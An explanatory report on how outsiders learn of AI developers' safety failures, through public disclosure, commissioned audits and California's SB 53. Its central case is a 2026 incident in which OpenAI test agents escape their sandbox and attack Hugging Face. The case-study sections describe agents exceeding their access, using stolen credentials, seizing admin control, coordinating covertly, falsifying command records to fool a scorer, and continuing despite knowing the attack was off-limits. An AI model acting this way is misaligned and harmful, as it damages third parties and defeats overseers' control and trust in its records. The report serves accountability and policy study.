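# Public Disclosure of AI Developers' Safety Failures and Private Third-Party Audits

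## Two ways outsiders learn how a developer handles safety

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They test their models before release, may use some of them only in-house, and keep records of what the models did. Outsiders rarely see those records. They learn how a developer handles safety mainly when someone makes a failure public or when the developer lets in an outside auditor, who reports the findings.

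In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors who would examine its models and safeguards, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

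### What the developer knows and others do not

A hospital choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium and a legislator drafting a bill all need to know how likely the model is to do something harmful and how quickly its developer would notice. So does a firm whose servers an escaped agent might attack, even though it may have no dealings with the developer. The developer has the best evidence on these questions, but it also profits from releasing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers, describes how this affects the market. Careful developers pay for safety work, careless ones can make similar claims more cheaply, and buyers struggle to tell them apart, a problem economists call adverse selection. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harms from their policies because they cannot characterise the risk.

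News reports from September 2026 give some idea of how much the public does not see. On September 16, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published six cases and was starting a new internal reporting process. Ten days later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The two figures count different things, and many of the cases under investigation may be trivial, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. But only the companies and the researchers working on those cases could say how many were trivial.

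Publishing everything would not solve the problem. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and a full description of a safeguard can help an attacker break it. Brundage and colleagues point out that much of the remaining information means little without an expert to interpret it.

### Disclosures, reports and audits

A *safety incident* is an event in which a model or a safeguard fails in a way that causes or could cause serious harm. For example, a model under test might obtain a password it should not have and use it to read another firm's files. If the password had expired and the model could not read the files, the event would be a *near miss*, a safety incident that could have caused serious harm but did not.

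*Public disclosure* is the release to everyone of information about a developer's safety failure. The developer, the victim or an outside researcher might publish it. It is called *government disclosure* when a state body releases the information through a lawsuit, a published test, an enforcement notice or a summary of reports it has received. A *confidential report* is one the developer sends to a government office without informing the public. People often call both public disclosure and confidential reporting "transparency", which obscures the fact that only public disclosure tells customers or victims anything. Brundage and colleagues use the word only for fully public information, and note that others also use it for private reports to a regulator.

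A *third-party audit* is a check of a developer's safety claims and practices by an outside body with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues divide auditors' work into verification and evaluation. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Evaluation* means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A university group that puts a thousand dangerous questions to a public chatbot has carried out an evaluation but not an audit, because it saw only what any customer could see.

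An older convention sorts audits by who conducts them. As Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Outsider Oversight*, a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a contractual partner (say, a city buying face-recognition software) conducts or orders a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. They warn that a consultant hired by the company may count as a third party and still be under its influence. A separate term, *commissioned audit*, is therefore useful for a third-party audit that takes place because the developer invited it and agreed its terms, whether or not the developer pays. At the start of 2026, most outside assessments of frontier developers that drew on non-public information were commissioned audits. Brundage and colleagues found that developers took part voluntarily and had substantial leverage over the contracts.

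### Finding, paying, publishing and punishing

People arguing over whether an investigation is "independent" tend to conflate four questions, which often have different people as their answers: who finds the failure, who pays for the search, who decides what is published, and who can punish the developer.

Outsiders sometimes discover safety failures themselves. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some other agent breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. Invited testers also find flaws. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI credits a US government testing centre with discovering two new security flaws in one of its products. But official testers can miss problems too. The US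 standards institute tested face-recognition systems regularly for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it took an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, to change this.

Audit funding raises a separate concern. Philanthropists and the developers themselves fund most AI assessment organisations. Auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine have a reason to be agreeable, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Insurers could pay instead, or the money could come from a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of these options because there is little evidence on which works best. Changing who pays would also not remove every pressure, since a non-profit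 that takes no money from a developer still depends on that developer for future access.

*Editorial control* is the power to approve, change or block what an auditor publishes, and a developer can have only part of it. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, described its contract terms in an announcement that thezvi quotes. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo can therefore publish an unfavorable conclusion, but OpenAI keeps some control over part of the evidence for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends firmer terms for evaluators who work inside a developer, under which they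 would keep editorial control, accept only narrowly defined redactions and report in detail at least every quarter.

A private auditor cannot fine a developer, so its findings have consequences only if someone else acts on them, such as an insurer who raises a premium or a customer who leaves. In its suit against OpenAI, by contrast, California is asking a court for injunctions, the surrender of profits and a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves, as IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), reviewers who agree to keep their findings confidential can make developers less averse to scrutiny and more open with them. If that is right, an auditor with no power to punish may sometimes learn more than a body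 with a subpoena, though the public may never hear what it learned.

### What outsiders can learn by each route

Disclosure usually concerns a failure that has already happened and that somebody noticed. Reuters found that companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they occurred. Disclosed failures are also a biased sample, because developers with better monitoring catch more failures and more candid developers publish more of what they catch. A long list of incidents can therefore reflect either bad safety or good detection. Still, a disclosed incident is a concrete event, and it shows that a kind of failure is possible, as the Hugging Face attack did, even if a company disputes what the event meant.

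An auditor with enough access can study ordinary practice without waiting for an incident, including how staff approve a training run, what the monitoring tools flag, what the board discussed, and which models the company uses only internally. The auditor may find failures that nobody inside had noticed. An auditor can also check whether a repair works. If a developer announces after an incident that it has strengthened the isolation of its test environment, an auditor can try to break out of it, while someone who only reads the announcement cannot test the claim. Brundage and colleagues note that government institutes in Britain and the United States have done something similar before product launches, and that developers fixed the problems the institutes found before releasing the products.

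Assessors work within an agreed scope. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR, another of OpenAI's assessors, will look at alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. An assessor with this brief has no particular reason to check how well the company guards its models against theft. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors seldom get more than a few weeks and often get only days, that a change to the system can soon make a conclusion misleading, and that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst that could occur. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a light check from a deep one. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean report to mean that there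 is no fraud, although the auditor promised much less.

The two routes can also support each other. Public disclosure gives auditors specific claims to check, and auditors can tell the public whether a disclosure left out anything important. METR did this on a small scale when it read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

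### Grounds for doubt

A government that goes to court is trying to win, so it will choose facts that help its case. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI as part of an investigation into the company's "complete lack of oversight". The office stated this conclusion before the company had answered. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that California called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Both descriptions fit the event, but they differ over what the company should have known beforehand. No court has yet ruled on the case.

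California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, the figure comes from OpenAI's statement to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It is still a serious admission. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As the defendant, OpenAI has an interest in describing the problem as one the whole industry shares.

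Auditors' dependence on the developers they assess is a problem. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) Even without a threat from the developer, assessors who want access to the next model may soften their conclusions, a risk that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Several of them work for organisations that conduct assessments, including METR and Apollo, so they are conceding a weakness in their own field, but they are also arguing for more such assessments.

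*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on what external assessments should cover or on how to disclose and act on the results. Companies can also misuse a sound method. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil-liberties organisation's testing methodology. Raji and colleagues observe that this did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected its photographs.

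### Two proposals from 2024

Researchers had worked on both routes before the incidents of 2026. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers regularly report safety information to governments, one another and independent experts. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems, so they wanted developers to report near misses and dangerous capabilities too. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of training. To encourage developers to join, the scheme would share other developers' safety information only with those that contributed their own. The public would not receive the reports, so the scheme counts as confidential reporting in the terms used here. California law and the European Union's code of practice have since made some incident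 reporting compulsory.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out who should conduct the audits. They found that public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body oversees them. The paper concludes that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, and could leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. The study describes how regimes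 divide the work but does not measure whether the division keeps people safe. Brundage and colleagues later supported private auditing more firmly, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace with the technology.

Neither proposal settles how the two routes affect each other, including whether disclosure makes audits less valuable. Once failures regularly become public, an audit may tell insurers and customers less that is new to them, and they may stop paying for it. Economists call this fall in private information-gathering crowding out. But a disclosure might equally show everyone how much they had been missing and lead them to seek an auditor. It is also unclear whether rewards and penalties bring more failures to light or fewer. A company that finds a near miss nobody else has noticed can fix it quietly, and a heavy penalty for safety failures gives it a stronger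 reason both to prevent the next one and to keep quiet about this one.

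## The Hugging Face attack and the outside investigation that followed

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a routine test. In early July 2026 OpenAI ran two of its models as agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, to measure how well they could break into computer systems. In each exercise, an agent receives software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". A program called the scorer then determines whether the agent has passed. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

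### From the attack to the reports

The agents got out of the test environment by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that they reached the open internet on July 8. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset. Between July 11 and July 13 agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its live service. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion in a blog post on July 16.

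On July 17 OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intrusion had exposed any OpenAI data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run but did not connect to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

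Both companies then added to their accounts. Hugging Face published a technical report in late July, and OpenAI gave more detail on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI also reported that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a review of what was public by August 16, treats such revisions as healthy if a company dates them openly. The outside investigators had published nothing by then. On August 26, OpenAI released its 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, released a 91-page joint report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

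### What Hugging Face and OpenAI established

Hugging Face's forensics team reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from the company's own server logs. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In his view, it was rather cautiously finding out what it could do. But Hugging Face could not read OpenAI's records of the agents, which showed how many there were and what led each of them to take part.

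OpenAI gives the fullest account of the damage. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched part of the attack from it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI.

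The report also contains admissions that no outsider could have supplied. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the internal software service. Late that month, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run. Responders worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company spent two days on repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

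OpenAI concluded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It added that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's report supports this account at least for June 27, when staff had identified the message board and let the run continue. The report does not explain why they thought this was safe. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI included almost none of the models' written reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning.

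### What the outside investigators added

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, supplied much of the information about the models that OpenAI had left out. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the 700 with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible.

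The agents had divided up the work. One of them, which had a large budget of computing time, handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin those agents' chance of passing, choosing ones whose time was nearly up. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, however long it ran. But they note that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

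Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for details of how their test was scored, which changed the public explanation of the attack. In July the usual account was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, for instance, described them as breaking in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the motive from the reasoning that the models write out as they work. Many of the agents had impossible exercises, in which the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise, including the impossible ones. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained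 by cheating. They wanted to know how the scorer worked, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find out.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they thought would check how they had obtained their flags. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already generated.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer, which is fair, but the exact percentages behind that conclusion deserve little weight. They had an AI system sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have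 time to inspect the sorting closely, and they consider the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases. OpenAI had read their drafts but still wrote in its own report that agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions relevant to their tasks. The investigators did not see that report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

Storing the answers more securely would not have helped much to prevent the attack, because the agents could already produce them. Removing the impossible exercises would probably have helped more. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that an impossible exercise pushes an agent to search widely for ways to cheat.

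The investigators also examined whether the agents recognised that the attack was off limits. In the samples they checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and some wrote about whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. A search found between three and six agents that thought of warning a human, but none of them did.

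The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, contain such a substitution. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the imagined scorer, not OpenAI's staff. However, Wijk and colleagues say that a more skilful forgery would have been harder to detect and that they may have missed some.

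### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI asked for the investigation and set its dates, so it was a commissioned audit. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, and on the same day OpenAI (2026) added a note about the work to its first public statement. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

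| Visit | Records available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 285; the full set of messages came late on the last day | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts | About 30% of the agents' activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | Somewhat over 90% of activity on the message board |

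The investigators measured these gaps. During the second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writer of only three of those. They told OpenAI that they might be missing important events and said so in their draft. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. They then traced 99 of a new sample of 100 messages to an agent in their records. The investigators had been ready to publish with the gaps as long as they could describe them, which may have encouraged OpenAI to fill them. Or OpenAI may simply have needed time to collect the data, as it told the investigators early in August.

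The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers and spoke with nine in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack and said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The model was behind most of the attack, so they could not experiment on it by, for example, changing its instructions to see whether it would behave differently.

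The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The first six resemble questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The period in scope was June 26 to July 13. Press reports often give July 7 to July 13, the period from which almost all the transcripts came.

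The investigation's scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well OpenAI had investigated it and planned its repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, repeats on Redwood's site that checking the claims in OpenAI's own report was also out of scope. The admissions about May and June therefore rest on OpenAI's word, apart from a few details that the investigators came across in the records.

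METR accepted no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, which the investigators value at about $400,000. They used up the credits on the analysis and took no income from them. Although the sum looks large for six days' work by three people, it is therefore a weaker reason to suspect bias than METR's need for future access.

The investigators used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators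 checked its work by hand where they could and caught several errors. They expect that others remain, and they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised most of these terms. One thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody outside was examining the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own servers. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the data fell short, and that the result was much better than having only the company's account. The criticism of the scope is hard to answer. The word "independent" is easier to defend for the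 analysis than for the choice of questions and dates, because the investigators designed and carried out the analysis themselves.

### OpenAI's influence on the published text

On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) examined how much control developers want over outside evaluators. It reported that OpenAI had redacted non-public information from the August report, and that METR and Redwood had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The investigators had already disclosed all of this in August, but Reuters brought it to a wider audience.

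Under the agreement, METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Wijk and colleagues give examples of what it removed. Their private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and details of how often the agents' environments had restarted. It said this was to protect intellectual property. The organizations exchanged drafts from August 1 until OpenAI sent its final redactions on August 24.

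The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. They stand by those conclusions, but acknowledge that METR relies on good working relationships with developers. They were also aware that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and they acknowledge that this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

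These statements are compatible, and together they show OpenAI had partial editorial control. Readers have good reason to trust the main findings, several of which are embarrassing for OpenAI. But the assurance about redactions does not cover emphasis and tone, and outsiders cannot tell how much those changed without seeing the earlier drafts. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence two days after the report came out, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. The joint report is more restrained, but that may have had nothing to do with OpenAI, since three people writing for two organisations will usually be more restrained than one person giving her own opinion.

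### How the disclosure led to an investigation

Before July, METR had already documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder. On July 28, after OpenAI's announcement, it called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results. It reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day. Wijk and colleagues say that the investigation sets a precedent, which suggests that earlier, less public incidents had not led developers to open their records in this way.

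Hugging Face's disclosure probably led to the outside investigation, though the order of events cannot prove it. OpenAI's own alert on July 19 did not depend on the blog post, and its staff would probably have found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face even without it. But the two companies could then have handled the matter privately, apart from any reports the law required. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, people wanted to know who had done it. When OpenAI answered that its own agents had, people wanted to know why, which gave OpenAI a reason to have an outsider explain. OpenAI also stood to gain from being seen to invite scrutiny, as one of the LessWrong critics complained.

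The investigation answered questions that neither company's July statement had settled. It showed that hundreds of agents had cooperated, that many had written that the attack was outside their task, and that most of them were trying to get to the scorer. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own logs. OpenAI had the evidence, but its own report included very little of the models' reasoning, and outsiders would have had reason to doubt excerpts that OpenAI alone had selected.

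### Questions left open

The dates excluded some of the most serious events. OpenAI says the agents kept breaking into its own infrastructure after losing access to Hugging Face. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the software service. Agents also gained administrator control over a group of OpenAI's servers. Wijk and colleagues did not have transcripts from this period. Their scope also excluded any attacks the agents made on other targets for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face.

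People outside OpenAI also cannot learn from this investigation why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. One of its researchers told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed instructions from strangers on a message board. Following this up was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI has announced tighter network controls, more monitoring of the models' reasoning and changes to training, but the investigators did not test any of these measures.

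It is also unclear how far the attack would have gone. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Hugging Face did not lock the rest out until the following day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut the agents down unexpectedly but do not know what it was.

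## Incident reports to governments, and governments' own tests

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because two companies chose to publish what they knew. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, already had a law, SB 53, that requires developers to report serious AI incidents to the state, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

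SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, as METR (2026) notes in a guide to frontier AI laws. The duty to report incidents applies regardless of revenue.

### What California makes reportable

A developer must report any "critical safety incident" that involves one of its frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators that September, lists four kinds:

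- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

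A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

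According to the committee, legislators amended the bill in response to its opponents, limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. As a result, a developer would have no duty under the first category to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody was hurt.

Under the statute's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both periods start at discovery, so weak monitoring can delay the duty to report indefinitely.

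The office must provide a reporting system that collects the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

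### From the state office to the public

The Office of Emergency Services has to review every report that a developer submits under SB 53. The office or the attorney general may then pass it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The public is not among the listed recipients, and the reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist who knew a report existed could not use that law to obtain it. The reports are therefore confidential unless somebody later decides to publish what they contain.

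The public is due to get an annual summary of the incidents that the office has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, lists the first as due on January 1, 2027. It will go to the Legislature and the governor, and it may contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

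If three developers reported five incidents in a year, a reader of the summary might learn the number of incidents and perhaps their kinds. A hospital choosing between two models would not learn which developers had the incidents or whether they had fixed the causes. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials will have trouble adding detail without making the company easy to guess. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the reporting threshold was too high, or that developers had failed to report.

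A confidential report can still be useful if the officials who receive it have the staff and authority to act on it. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the internal-use summaries would help the state's cybersecurity centre identify patterns that attackers might exploit (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). But Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of the reporting and gets little of the benefit.

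### Whether the Hugging Face attack qualified

Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with the definition in July, when only the companies' first statements were public. They quickly ruled out the three of its four categories that require actual harm. The attack did resemble the conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control. But Arnold and Llerena wrote that it caused "limited monetary harm and no physical injury", far below the thresholds of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. The loss-of-control category doesn't apply for the same reason, regardless of how much control OpenAI had lost.

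That leaves deception, which applies only if every condition holds at once. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every means available, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The outside investigators' report in August supplied some of the missing evidence by showing that some agents had disguised commands in their records. However, they did so to mislead a scorer that they assumed was checking their work. A lawyer for the state could argue that a scorer is one of the developer's controls. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that, as far as anyone could tell, no such check existed.

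The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but one designed to elicit hacking within a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena knew of nothing suggesting that it was meant to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

They considered the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do, and they thought this attack was far from causing mass injury. The case that the attack met the condition became stronger in August, when the investigators showed how many agents had cooperated and how often they had recognised that the attack was outside their task. A court would still need some link between that behaviour and a disaster on the scale the law describes. The later evidence put the attack closer to the fourth category than it had seemed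 in July, but not clearly inside it.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the law requires a developer to report only after it has established that its model was deceptive and that the risk has risen, although reports are meant to help people find out both things.

California gave its answer at the August hearing, where Snow said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" without going through the categories. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, responded by listing the conditions as she understood them: the computing and spending thresholds, injury or death to 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage. She did not mention deception. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left it out and described the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more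 than $1 billion in damage. It is therefore unclear whether officials had considered deception, the one category that might have applied. They also reached their view at least 16 days before the outside investigators published.

In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside it. OpenAI's witness at the hearing said he could not give a legal classification of the incident until the company had finished its investigation.

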